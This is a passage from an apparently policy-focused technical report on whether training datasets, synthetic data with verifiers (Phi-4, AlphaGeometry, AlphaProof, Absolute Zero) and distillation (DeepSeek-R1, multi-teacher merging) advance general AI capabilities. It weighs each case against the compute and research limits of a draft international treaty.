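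| Calling several software functions at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Long tasks across 32 software applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The last result is the most interesting, because the tasks included grading coursework and managing servers, which have little to do with selling computer parts. Training on a thousand tasks seems to have made the model better at office work in general. But Surge AI sells such environments and ran the test itself, on a single model. It also didn't compare the expert-written tasks with cheaper ones, so we don't know how much the experts contributed.

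A training run like this would probably fall outside both main parts of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Even if each attempt took 100,000 tokens, the run would use about 3 × 10^20 FLOP by the standard formula, far below the level that requires approval. The treaty's article on research would not cover it either, because commissioning more tasks of a familiar kind does not improve a method.

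### Four ways to draw the line

Officials could classify a dataset by why someone collected it, who buys it, what form it takes, or what it does for a general model. These criteria all lead to the same classification for the Protein Data Bank, but often to different ones for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Purpose | Buyer | Format | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein Data Bank | Exempt | Exempt, since it is free | Exempt | Exempt, since the known gains are in biology |
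| Harvard's books | Unclear | Exempt, since they are free | Exempt | Unknown |
| UberWeb | Restricted | Restricted | Exempt, since it is ordinary text | Restricted if a small gain counts |
| Expert-written tasks | Restricted | Depends on the customer | Restricted | Restricted if gains carry over |

Judging a dataset by its purpose fails for Harvard's books. Google started scanning them more than a decade before current language models existed, so the scanning wasn't meant for training them, but the 2025 release was partly meant for AI training. If officials judged the release instead of the scanning, a library could pass the test by publishing the same text as a resource for historians, and AI developers could still download it.

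Mercor's customer list is a poor guide to whether its work advances AI capabilities. Foody writes that AI laboratories and ordinary companies draw on the same experts, evaluation methods and training infrastructure, and that Mercor applies what it learns from one group to the other. Mercor names Citi as a customer, and tasks that a bank commissions to check its own software could therefore help Mercor make better tasks for OpenAI. Mercor expects less than a third of its revenue to come from foundation-model companies by 2030, which would make the customer list an even poorer guide.

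A rule based on format would cover any realistic task that comes with a rubric, so it would stop useful testing. Surge AI built the simulated shop to evaluate models as well as to train them, and a hospital checking whether an AI assistant gave safe advice would need the same kind of material. Limiting the rule to rubrics written by human experts would miss those written by models. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models wrote the rubrics, and training on only 1,000 to 3,000 examples still improved scores on general reasoning tests.

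Measuring the effect on a general model comes closest to a restriction's purpose, but the result can depend on which model officials use. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two small models on mathematics. Average accuracy on tests outside mathematics fell by 1.8 points in one model and rose by 1.4 in the other, and both changes were statistically significant. Officials would have judged the training harmless to the treaty's aims if they had used the first model, but capability-advancing if they had used the second.

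Measuring a dataset's effect is still the best of the four tests. Officials can reduce its errors by trying the dataset on several models, whereas a developer can defeat the other tests by changing a label, a contract or a file. These trials take time and money, so officials could choose which datasets to test by looking at the buyer and the format.

### Medical data that improves general reasoning

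A team that collects medical problems to train a medical model will usually start from a general language model, and the training may improve that model at other things. The draft treaty's exemption for specific applications ends where research advances general capabilities, so it may not protect the team, even though the model is meant for medicine.

*MedCalc-R1* (2026) describes such a case. The researchers used reinforcement learning to teach a model medical calculations, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Scores rose on both, with the larger gain on GPQA. The researchers attribute the gains more to rewards that check each step of the working than to medical knowledge. If they are right, the medical data could stay exempt, but the reward method would be restricted because it also works outside medicine.

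Other experiments suggest that this kind of transfer is common but uneven. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that training on science, logic or puzzles made a small model better at mathematics. Hu and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 questions from subjects other than mathematics and programming. It improved significantly at mathematics but got worse at knowledge-based questions in fields such as law and medicine, the kind of task it had trained on. Two models that other developers had trained on financial questions did worse both on their own kind of task and on others.

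A general gain after medical training may not come from the medical data, because reinforcement learning can bring out abilities that a model already has. Experiments with meaningless rewards, which the Olmo team noted, suggest this. The gains may also matter little at the frontier. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) finds that training on other subjects helps much less on hard mathematics and programming tests than on easier ones.

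A fairer test would compare the medical data with data that developers can already get. Officials could train one copy of a model on the medical problems and another on the same number of public mathematics problems. If the second copy improved as much in general reasoning, the medical data would give developers nothing new, and exempting it would do little harm. In *When Domains Interact*, mathematics problems raised mathematics scores more than problems from any other subject did, so many medical datasets would probably pass. The ones most likely to fail are cases that specialists write to be too hard for the best current models, which developers pay for because they can't find them elsewhere.

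The exemption also gives researchers a reason not to test their models for general improvement. The MedCalc-R1 team revealed such an improvement by running two tests that a medical product did not need. If the team had run only medical tests, the same model would have looked exempt under the draft treaty. Officials would therefore have to run the general tests themselves.

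## Synthetic data that takes a student past its teacher: Phi-4 and AlphaGeometry

Specialists charge a lot to write hard problems, so developers would like models to write the problems and solutions instead. In 2024, two systems trained on synthetic data outperformed the systems that had generated it. Microsoft's Phi-4, a small model, scored higher than its teacher in mathematics and science, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved geometry problems that the software behind its training data could not. It isn't obvious how a student can do this, because copying a teacher reproduces the teacher's mistakes, and copying imperfectly adds new ones.

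### Model collapse

The best-known reason for pessimism comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on such text from 115 to 34. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block, and trained a new model on the generated text. They repeated the process, training each new model on text generated by the previous one. When prompted with a passage about medieval church towers, the first model produced muddled text about church architecture, while the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

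This decline is called model collapse, and it begins with the loss of rare events. Suppose one in every million pages that a model writes mentions a particular disease, and a developer samples a million pages to train the next model. The probability that none of them mentions the disease is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

In that case the next model and its successors learn nothing about the disease. The outputs also become more and more alike in later generations. Shumailov and colleagues prove that if each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous one, the curve's width eventually shrinks to zero.

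The proof assumes that each generation learns only from the one before it. In a second experiment, the team kept a random 10 per cent of the original text in every generation's training data, and performance fell only slightly. Developers usually keep much more than that. Even Olmo 3's midtraining mixture, which relied heavily on synthetic text, was more than 40 per cent other material.

### Keeping the original data

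Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested that assumption. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories, and had each generation of models write a new set of stories as large as the original set. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the loss on test stories rose with every generation. When the team added the new stories to all the earlier ones, the loss stayed level or fell. The larger amount of data does not explain the difference, because models trained on an equally large but fully synthetic set still got worse, though more slowly.

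They also worked out the mathematics for a simple linear model. Let e be the test error after fitting the original data. If each generation's data replaces the last, the error after n generations is n × e, which grows without limit. If the data accumulates, the new data makes up an ever smaller share of the total, and the error stays below

e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) ≈ 1.64 × e

The result is weaker for images. In models trained to generate faces, accumulating the data slowed the decline but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

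*What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* cites several other studies that found the same benefit from keeping the original data, and *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions. So collapse is a real risk, but careful developers can avoid it. To improve a model rather than just keep it from getting worse, they also have to select among its outputs.

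### A worked example of selection

It is often easier to recognise a correct answer than to produce one. Suppose a teacher model answers a certain kind of problem correctly 30 per cent of the time, and a developer samples eight independent answers to each problem. The probability that at least one is correct is

1 − 0.7^8 ≈ 0.94

If a perfect verifier then discards every wrong answer, the developer has correct solutions to 94 per cent of the problems, from a teacher that usually fails. Suppose instead that the verifier accepts all the correct answers and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

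0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.81

A student trained on these answers, 81 per cent of which are correct, may solve similar problems on the first attempt more often than the teacher does.

The same verifier is much less useful on problems that the teacher rarely solves:

| Teacher's accuracy | At least one correct answer in eight | Correct share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94% | 81% |
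| 10% | 57% | 53% |
| 1% | 8% | 9% |

At 1 per cent accuracy, the developer would need about 284 samples per problem to have a 94 per cent chance of getting at least one correct answer. For 81 per cent of the accepted answers to be correct, the verifier could accept only about one in every 420 wrong answers. Harder problems therefore need both more computation and a more reliable verifier.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, prove a result that shows how reliable a verifier has to be. They consider questions with two possible answers. The teacher is wrong with probability p, and the verifier accepts correct answers with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. With unlimited data, the student becomes perfectly accurate if p is below

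p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and gets everything wrong if p is above it. The condition amounts to requiring that more than half of the accepted answers are correct. The verifier in the example has a p* of 0.91, so it could rescue the teachers that are wrong 70 or 90 per cent of the time but not the one that is wrong 99 per cent of the time. Without a verifier p* is 0.5, and even the best of these teachers would ruin the student. Real problems are more forgiving in one respect, since wrong answers to an open question often differ from one another and may not all push the student in the same direction.

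The calculation also assumes that the samples are independent and the problems equally hard. A teacher would also average 30 per cent if it solved half of its problems 60 per cent of the time and never solved the other half. Eight samples would then give correct answers to only half the problems, and more samples would hardly help.

Feng and colleagues tested whether a model could recognise good answers as well as it could produce them. They trained it to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. When the model gave a single answer, it was accurate to within 1 per cent in 20.2 per cent of cases. At least one of its 50 most likely answers was that accurate in 60.4 per cent of cases, but selecting the answer with the highest probability lowered the figure to 19.2 per cent. The model could produce good answers but could not pick them out. A more capable model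 is not always a better judge. When the team selected news summaries written by Llama 2, using Llama 3 to select them gave worse results than using Llama 2.

### How Microsoft made Phi-4's training data

Phi-4 is a 14-billion-parameter language model that Microsoft introduced in December 2024. Its main teacher was GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI. According to *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024), 40 per cent of the pretraining mixture was synthetic text and another 15 per cent was web pages that a model had rewritten. The rest was filtered web text, code, and material such as books and academic papers.

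The Phi-4 team made 50 types of synthetic dataset, totalling about 400 billion tokens. Most began with a "seed", a passage or question from a human source. A model turned the seed into exercises, discussions or worked reasoning through several rounds of prompting, and in some cases a model then criticised and revised its own draft.

Several steps also tested the material:

- For questions collected from websites, a model wrote several independent answers. The team dropped questions on which all the answers agreed, as too easy, and those on which none agreed, as too hard or unclear. For the remaining questions, they used the most common answer as the correct one.
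- For programming, the team started from existing code and had a model write an instruction that would call for it. A model then wrote new code from the instruction, and the team kept the pair only if the new code closely matched the original.
- The team ran synthetic code against tests.

Abdin and colleagues also argue that synthetic text is easier to learn from than human-written text. A person may write the answer to a mathematics problem before the reasoning, so a model trained on that text has to predict the answer before any of the steps. A solution generated by a model comes in an order that another model can follow.

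### Where Phi-4 beat its teacher

Phi-4 scored higher than GPT-4o on two of the 13 tests that Abdin and colleagues report and lower on the other 11. Some of the results were:

| Test | Phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 80.4 | 74.6 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 75.4 | 75.6 |
| MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 84.8 | 88.1 |
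| HumanEval (programming) | 82.6 | 90.6 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 63.0 | 84.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.0 | 39.4 |

Leaked questions probably don't explain the lead in mathematics. Phi-4 again beat much larger models on American school competitions from November 2024, which took place after the team had collected all the training data. The lead on GPQA is less certain, because 5.5 points amounts to about 11 questions on the 198-question version the team used.

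After training on worked answers, Phi-4 was already ahead of GPT-4o on MATH, with a score of 77.1, but still behind on GPQA, with 47.3. It overtook GPT-4o on GPQA only when the team trained it on pairs of better and worse responses.

For the first set of pairs, the team looked for single tokens that strongly affect whether a solution succeeds. They took questions with known answers, sampled many continuations from different points in a solution, and checked how many reached the right answer. Where one token sharply raised or lowered the success rate, they paired it with an alternative. Training on these pairs raised the GPQA score to 53.6. For the second set, GPT-4o compared whole responses written by itself, an older OpenAI model and Phi-4. Adding this set raised the score to 56.1. With the second set alone, the score was 52.4, slightly above GPT-4o's own. This fits the idea that a teacher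 can judge better than it can write, though a difference that small could be chance.

The team also collected tens of millions of human-written problems and solutions for Phi-4, and found that human questions were substantially more effective than synthetic ones. Phi-4 therefore surpassed its teacher after learning a good deal from other sources.

Phi-4's weakest results are in factual knowledge, which a verifier for mathematics does not supply. The SimpleQA score exaggerates this weakness, because the team trained Phi-4 to decline questions instead of guessing. But the team also trained an experimental 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic data alone. It scored 14.8 points lower than an earlier Phi model on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, though it matched or beat that model on the other seven tests.

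### Rewriting web pages

When the team replaced half of the experimental model's synthetic data with rewritten web pages, the deficit on TriviaQA fell to 7.7 points. Rewriting takes less skill from the teacher than solving problems does, because the original page supplies the facts. It can also make those facts easier for the trained model to use. Abdin and colleagues explain that if a fact appears only in the style of a web forum, the model will assign it a low probability in a conversation with a user.

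*BeyondWeb* (2025) describes a large dataset of rewritten web text from DatologyAI, the company behind UberWeb. The company claims that models learn up to 7.7 times faster from it than from ordinary open web text, and 2.7 times faster than from the synthetic part of Nvidia's Nemotron-CC. A model with 8 billion parameters scored 2.6 percentage points higher when trained on BeyondWeb than on Nvidia's data. DatologyAI, which sells data curation, ran the comparison itself. The speed-up covers only training, so a developer who had to rewrite the text first would save less compute overall.

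### AlphaGeometry's training data

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry needed no human examples or teacher model. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) generated its training data with a symbolic engine, a program that derives new facts by applying fixed rules of geometry and algebra. The engine uses no machine learning, and every step it takes is logically valid.

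An engine of this kind struggles when a proof needs an extra point or line that the problem does not mention. There are infinitely many points to try, and no rule for choosing one. Trinh and colleagues trained a language model to make the choice, using data that they produced as follows:

1. Draw a random figure. For example, take a triangle ABC in which AB and AC are equal, and let D be the midpoint of BC.
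2. Run the engine until it can derive nothing more. Here it finds that triangles ABD and ACD have equal sides, so the angles at B and C are equal.
3. Trace each conclusion back to the smallest set of premises and steps that it needs.
4. Look for points that the proof uses but the statement does not need. The statement that the angles at B and C are equal makes sense without D, so the construction of D moves from the problem into the proof.
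5. Train the language model on the result. It now has an example of a problem about an isosceles triangle whose solution begins by adding the midpoint of BC.

The method works because making such a problem is much easier than solving it, just as multiplying two large primes is much easier than factoring the product. The engine only reasons forwards from a complete figure, but the model learns to find the missing part of an incomplete one.

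Trinh and colleagues sampled nearly a billion sets of premises. After removing duplicates, they had 100 million theorems with proofs, and about 9 million of the proofs used an added point. They trained a model with 151 million parameters on all 100 million, then again on the 9 million. To solve a new problem, the engine first derives everything it can. If that doesn't produce a proof, the model proposes a new point and the engine runs again, and this repeats until they find a proof or run out of attempts.

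AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, close to the average for a gold medallist. The best earlier program had solved ten. None of the 30 problems appeared in the training data. The engine solved 14 without the model, 15 with suggestions from GPT-4, and 18 with rules written by human experts for adding points.

These figures show how much selection can achieve when verification is perfect. But they cover only classical plane geometry, and the program's language could express only 75 per cent of the Olympiad's geometry problems. Because AlphaGeometry can only do this kind of geometry, it would probably fall under the exemption for specific applications in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

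An inspector would have found little sign of this work. The team generated the data in 72 hours on 100,000 ordinary processors, using none of the specialised chips that governments propose to track. Training took at most about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, estimated by applying the standard formula to the settings in the paper, which is below the level that requires approval.

### AlphaProof and Absolute Zero

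AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, extends this approach to other areas of mathematics. It uses Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check line by line. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, started with about a million problems in ordinary language and had a model translate them into about 80 million formal ones. Many translations did not match the original problem, but AlphaProof could still learn by proving or disproving them.

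AlphaProof then searched for proofs, Lean checked them, and the model trained on the results. At the 2024 Olympiad it solved three of the five problems outside geometry. Together with a newer version of AlphaGeometry, it earned a score equivalent to a silver medal, although some solutions took days of computation.

The main training phase took about 80,000 chip-days. Google rates the chip at roughly 9 × 10^14 operations a second, so the total would be about 6 × 10^24 FLOP at full speed. Even at a fifth of that speed, the total would exceed the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. But much of the computation went into searching for proofs, which the draft's limits on training might not cover.

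Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single model write its own problems as well as solve them. Each problem consists of a short program, an input and an output, one of which the model has to work out from the other two. Python, the programming language, runs the program and checks the answer. When writing problems, the model receives a reward of

1 − success rate

where the success rate is the share of its own attempts that solve the problem. The reward is zero if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. A problem that the model solves a quarter of the time therefore earns 0.75, and an impossible one earns nothing.

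Although the problems were all about code, this training raised the average mathematics scores of two models with 7 billion parameters by 10.9 and 15.2 points. The method also beat, by an average of 1.8 points across mathematics and code, earlier methods that used tens of thousands of human-written examples. The gain grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion.

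Zhao and colleagues describe this as training with zero data, but the models had already learned from a great deal of existing text, and the method may partly bring out abilities they already had. It still poses a difficulty for the draft treaty, which would let officials examine all the training data before approving a run, because the training problems do not exist until the run is under way.

### Where the new information comes from

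All of these systems improve by using more than the teacher's answers. The verifier identifies which answers are correct, and the search finds correct answers that the model would rarely give on its first attempt.

A student trained on filtered synthetic data picks up the verifier's errors. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a model trained repeatedly on its own filtered output. In the paper's linear model, filtering reduces random error but pulls the student towards the verifier's estimate of the truth. The student improves as long as that estimate is better than its own, but in the long run it converges to the verifier's estimate. A stricter verifier changes how fast this happens but not the end point, and a biased one can eventually make the student worse again.

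They tested the idea on a program that draws handwritten digits. They trained it on 500 real images, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. Its digits degenerated into blurs without a verifier, but when a verifier rejected bad images, they came to look about as clear as those of a program trained on all 60,000 images in the collection.

Good verifiers exist mainly for formal proofs, programs and games, and even a program that passes all its tests can be wrong. Hubert and colleagues explain that for mathematics in ordinary language, developers check final answers against known solutions or compare the steps using systems they cannot fully trust. Checking against known solutions works only for problems that somebody has already solved.

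An essay, a legal strategy or a diagnosis usually can't be checked both quickly and with certainty. Developers can use another model as a judge, as Microsoft did, or pay experts to write rubrics, as Surge AI did for its simulated shop. Both are imperfect verifiers, and the worked example suggests they will fail first on the hardest problems.

AlphaGeometry's method is also hard to transfer to other fields. According to Trinh and colleagues, another field would need a formal description of its objects, a way to generate random premises, a reasoning engine, and a procedure for tracing conclusions back to their premises. They note that combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, did not yet have a good enough formal language.

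### Why verified data can raise the frontier

A developer that already has the best model has no better one to imitate. Zhao and colleagues make this point about training on worked answers, and add that human experts cannot write enough of them. Imitation alone therefore usually cannot improve the best model.

With a verifier, the leading developer can use its own best model as the teacher. If the model in the worked example improved from 30 to 50 per cent, at least one of eight samples would be correct 99.6 per cent of the time, and the model would occasionally solve some problems that had been out of reach. The developer could train on those answers and repeat the process until the verifier's errors or the cost of searching outweighed the gains.

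Some of the gains from such training probably come only from saving search, as the model learns to give at once an answer that it could already have found in many attempts. Results from AlphaProof suggest that not all of the gains are of this kind. The final version solved about 30 per cent of past Olympiad problems with only 300 steps of search per problem, a level that earlier versions could not reach even with far more search.

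Phi-4 shows that a model can outperform its teacher without advancing the frontier. When Microsoft published its results, Alibaba's QwQ, an open-weight model that writes out long chains of reasoning, already did better on the November 2024 math competitions, but it cost about ten times as much to run. Phi-4 mainly brought strong mathematical reasoning to a small, cheap model. By the standard formula, its pretraining took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so a developer could repeat it under the proposed cap with official approval.

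A ban on learning from stronger models would miss AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof and Absolute Zero, because none of them got its solutions from one. A ban on verifiers would cover them, but it would also stop mathematicians from checking their proofs in Lean and programmers from testing their code. A narrower ban could target research on the loop that connects a verifier to training, which includes choosing problems, allocating search and deciding which results to train on. This research serves mainly to make models more capable. But the same loop can train a narrow geometry program or a general model, so an official would still have to find out which one the researchers were building.

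## Distillation into smaller models: DeepSeek-R1

Phi-4 is unusual because developers who use distillation rarely expect the student to outperform the teacher. They usually want a model that is nearly as good and much cheaper to run. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a large model that reasons at length before it answers, along with six smaller models trained on its output. DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could perform as well without a teacher.

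### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model gives every possible next token a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / (sum of exp(zⱼ / T) over all tokens j)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives "Canberra" a score of 6, "Sydney" 3 and "purple" 0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 95, 4.7 and 0.2 per cent. At a temperature of 3, they are 67, 24 and 9 per cent.

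A student model trained on the text alone learns only that the next word was "Canberra", while one trained on the teacher's probabilities also learns that "Sydney" is a much more reasonable mistake than "purple". *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues, proposed training the student at a high temperature, so that these small differences in probability have more effect on its training.

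The student minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

loss = T² × sum of pᵢ × log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature T, and the loss is zero when they are equal. Raising the temperature shrinks the loss's adjustments to the student by a factor of about T². If the developer also trains on the correct answers, multiplying this loss by T² keeps the two sets of adjustments in proportion. A high temperature may not help with language models. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) got their best students at a temperature of 1 in *Distillation Scaling Laws*.

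This method needs the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, often over 100,000 tokens, at every position in the text. The developer therefore usually needs a copy of the teacher, and both models must split text into tokens the same way.

### Training on the teacher's text

DeepSeek used a simpler method for its small models. The teacher writes answers, and the student trains on them as it would on any other text:

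loss = −log(student's probability for the token that the teacher wrote)

The student no longer receives the probability the teacher assigned to "Sydney", but it can learn from any model that produces text. A customer can therefore distil a model through a paid service, even if the owner forbids it.

The weakness of this method is that the student is trained only on text written by the teacher. In use, the student has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes, and the training data may contain few examples of recovering from mistakes like those.

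### Grading what the student writes

On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the answer and the teacher grade it. At each token the teacher calculates its own probabilities, and the training program moves the student towards them. The usual loss is the KL divergence with the two models swapped:

loss = sum of qᵢ × log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The original version mainly penalises a student for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher, while the swapped version mainly penalises it for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. With the swapped version, a student that lacks the capacity to copy everything will concentrate on the teacher's most probable tokens. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this as exactly what transferring a capability requires.

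A variant that needs less compute scores only the token the student wrote, with a reward of log p − log q. If the student gave a token a probability of q = 0.5 and the teacher gives it p = 0.05, the reward is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. Every token gets its own reward, whereas reinforcement learning with a verifier often gives one reward for a whole answer.

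*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) tried this with a teacher and students of the same size. The teacher, which had been trained on school arithmetic problems, solved 20.5 per cent of the test problems, and the students started at 14.4 per cent. After distillation the students outperformed the teacher, and those trained on their own attempts did best. A student can therefore beat its teacher even without a verifier, at least on a narrow test with a weak teacher.

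### DeepSeek-R1 and its six students

DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes both the teacher and the students. The company started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. By the standard formula, pretraining it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, over three times the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks on the answers then raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The output of this version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek added training on readable examples and more reinforcement learning to make R1.

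To train the students, DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 samples, mostly mathematics and programming problems with worked reasoning. It reports that creating this kind of data took 5,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $10,000. It then fine-tuned six open-weight models (four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family) for two or three passes over the samples, without any reinforcement learning.

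The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming contest problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters (Qwen) | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, 7 billion (Qwen) | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 8 billion (Llama) | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
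| Student, 14 billion (Qwen) | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 32 billion (Qwen) | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 70 billion (Llama) | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Same 32-billion Qwen base, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics but scored far below it in science and programming, so the transfer was uneven. No student matched R1 on any of the three tests.

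Training the student models took little compute. At about 5,400 tokens per sample, three passes over the data would take about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter student and 5.4 × 10^21 for the largest. Neither run would need approval under the draft treaty.

### Imitation against discovery

The most informative comparison is between the two models with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained one with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems, and the other only on the 800,000 samples. The distilled model scored 25.6 percentage points higher on the AIME, or almost eight of the 30 problems, and also led on every other test in the comparison. If the reinforcement learning used as many answers per step as R1-Zero's did, the model trained that way wrote over five million answers of its own.

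A likely reason is that a verifier helps little on problems a small model almost never solves, while R1's solutions show the model a method it would rarely have found. In DeepSeek's early experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve performance on the AIME, and the models started repeating themselves as their answers got longer.

Small models can still gain some reasoning ability from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek applied it to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before any company had published long reasoning of this kind. The resulting model scored 22.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's own finished version. On the 2025 AIME, which was written after Alibaba released the model, the scores were 18.1 and 4.6 per cent.

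DeepSeek chose an old model for this test because newer ones may have seen such reasoning in their pretraining data. DeepSeek says that it pretrained its own base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. Some distillation is therefore unintentional, and a developer might not be able to avoid it altogether.

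The distilled model benefited from all the compute DeepSeek had used on R1, so the comparison doesn't show that distillation is more efficient overall. The comparison also tested only one recipe for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Distillation and reinforcement learning also work well together, as in Olmo 3's post-training.

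### When distillation beats ordinary pretraining

Busbridge and colleagues, mostly at Apple, asked how a developer with a fixed amount of compute should divide it between teacher and student. They trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, using the teacher's probabilities throughout, and fitted a formula for the student's loss. In simplified form:

student loss = teacher loss + g × (A / (student parameters)^α + B / (student tokens)^β)^γ

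The factor g depends on how strong the teacher is relative to the student, and the other letters are constants. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. The formula predicted losses to within about 1 per cent. However, Busbridge and colleagues observed that a strong student sometimes ended with a lower loss than a weak teacher, which is impossible in the formula because the second term is always positive.

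Improving the teacher model improves the student only up to a point. Beyond that, the teacher becomes too hard for the student to imitate, and further improvements make the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

As with DistilBERT, the saving depends on whether the developer has to pay for the teacher. With the approximations used for ordinary training, the total cost is roughly

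6 × (student parameters) × (student tokens) + 2 × (teacher parameters) × (student tokens) + 6 × (teacher parameters) × (teacher tokens)

The three terms are the compute used to train the student, to run the teacher to get its probabilities, and to train the teacher. For example, a student might have 7 billion parameters and be trained on 140 billion tokens, and its teacher might have 70 billion parameters and be trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training the student then takes about 5.9 × 10^21 FLOP, running the teacher 2.0 × 10^22, and training the teacher 5.9 × 10^23.

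A developer who already has the teacher needs about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP to distill the small model. One who must also train the teacher needs 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which is enough for ordinary training of the small model on 14.6 trillion tokens. Busbridge and colleagues find that ordinary training always gives the lower loss in this second case. Distillation is more efficient only if a teacher already exists or the developer will also use the teacher for something else, such as serving customers or training a family of students.

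Even when the teacher's compute isn't counted, ordinary training catches up with distillation given enough data or compute, because the text itself is a more accurate training target than an imperfect teacher's predictions. Larger students need more data or compute to reach this point.

These results explain why published models matter so much for distillation. Any developer can use a strong open-weight model as a teacher without paying to train it. But the study measured only how well models predict ordinary web text. R1 had learned a way of reasoning that is rare on the web, so its students might never have gained the same ability from more pretraining on web pages.

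### Merging several specialists into one student

Several developers now use distillation as a late step in making their strongest models, which makes it harder to defend the common view that distillation spreads existing capability and never raises the frontier. The models distilled from R1 do fit that view.

The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi describes one such process in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). Xiaomi started with one general model and trained it into specialists in different subjects, each with its own rewards. The specialists then taught a single student model by grading the answers it generated. The teachers were no larger than the student.

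DeepSeek did much the same for its next generation of models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes more than ten teachers, for subjects such as mathematics, programming and following instructions. Each specialist first trained on examples from its field and then went through reinforcement learning. The student minimised a weighted sum:

loss = w₁ × KL(student, teacher 1) + w₂ × KL(student, teacher 2) + …

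Distillation replaced an earlier stage in which DeepSeek trained one model by reinforcement learning on mixed subjects. DeepSeek says that mixing subjects this way, or averaging the parameters of specialist models, often worsens performance, and that distillation largely avoids the problem.

The method spread quickly. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a student with seven teachers, and the Solar Open 2 team used twelve. A student can forget things none of its teachers specialises in. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) notes that Nvidia dealt with this in Nemotron 3 Ultra by adding an earlier version of the student as another teacher.

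Merging can produce a model with greater general capability than any of its teachers. Suppose a mathematics specialist scores 80 in mathematics and 55 in programming, and a programming specialist scores the reverse, so each averages 67.5. A student that scores 78 in both subjects is slightly worse than the specialist in each, but its average is over ten points higher than either teacher's. If no other model did as well, distillation would have raised the frontier of general capability. *MOPD* (2026), which examines Xiaomi's method, reports that the merged MiMo-V2-Flash even matched or exceeded the relevant specialist on most tests.

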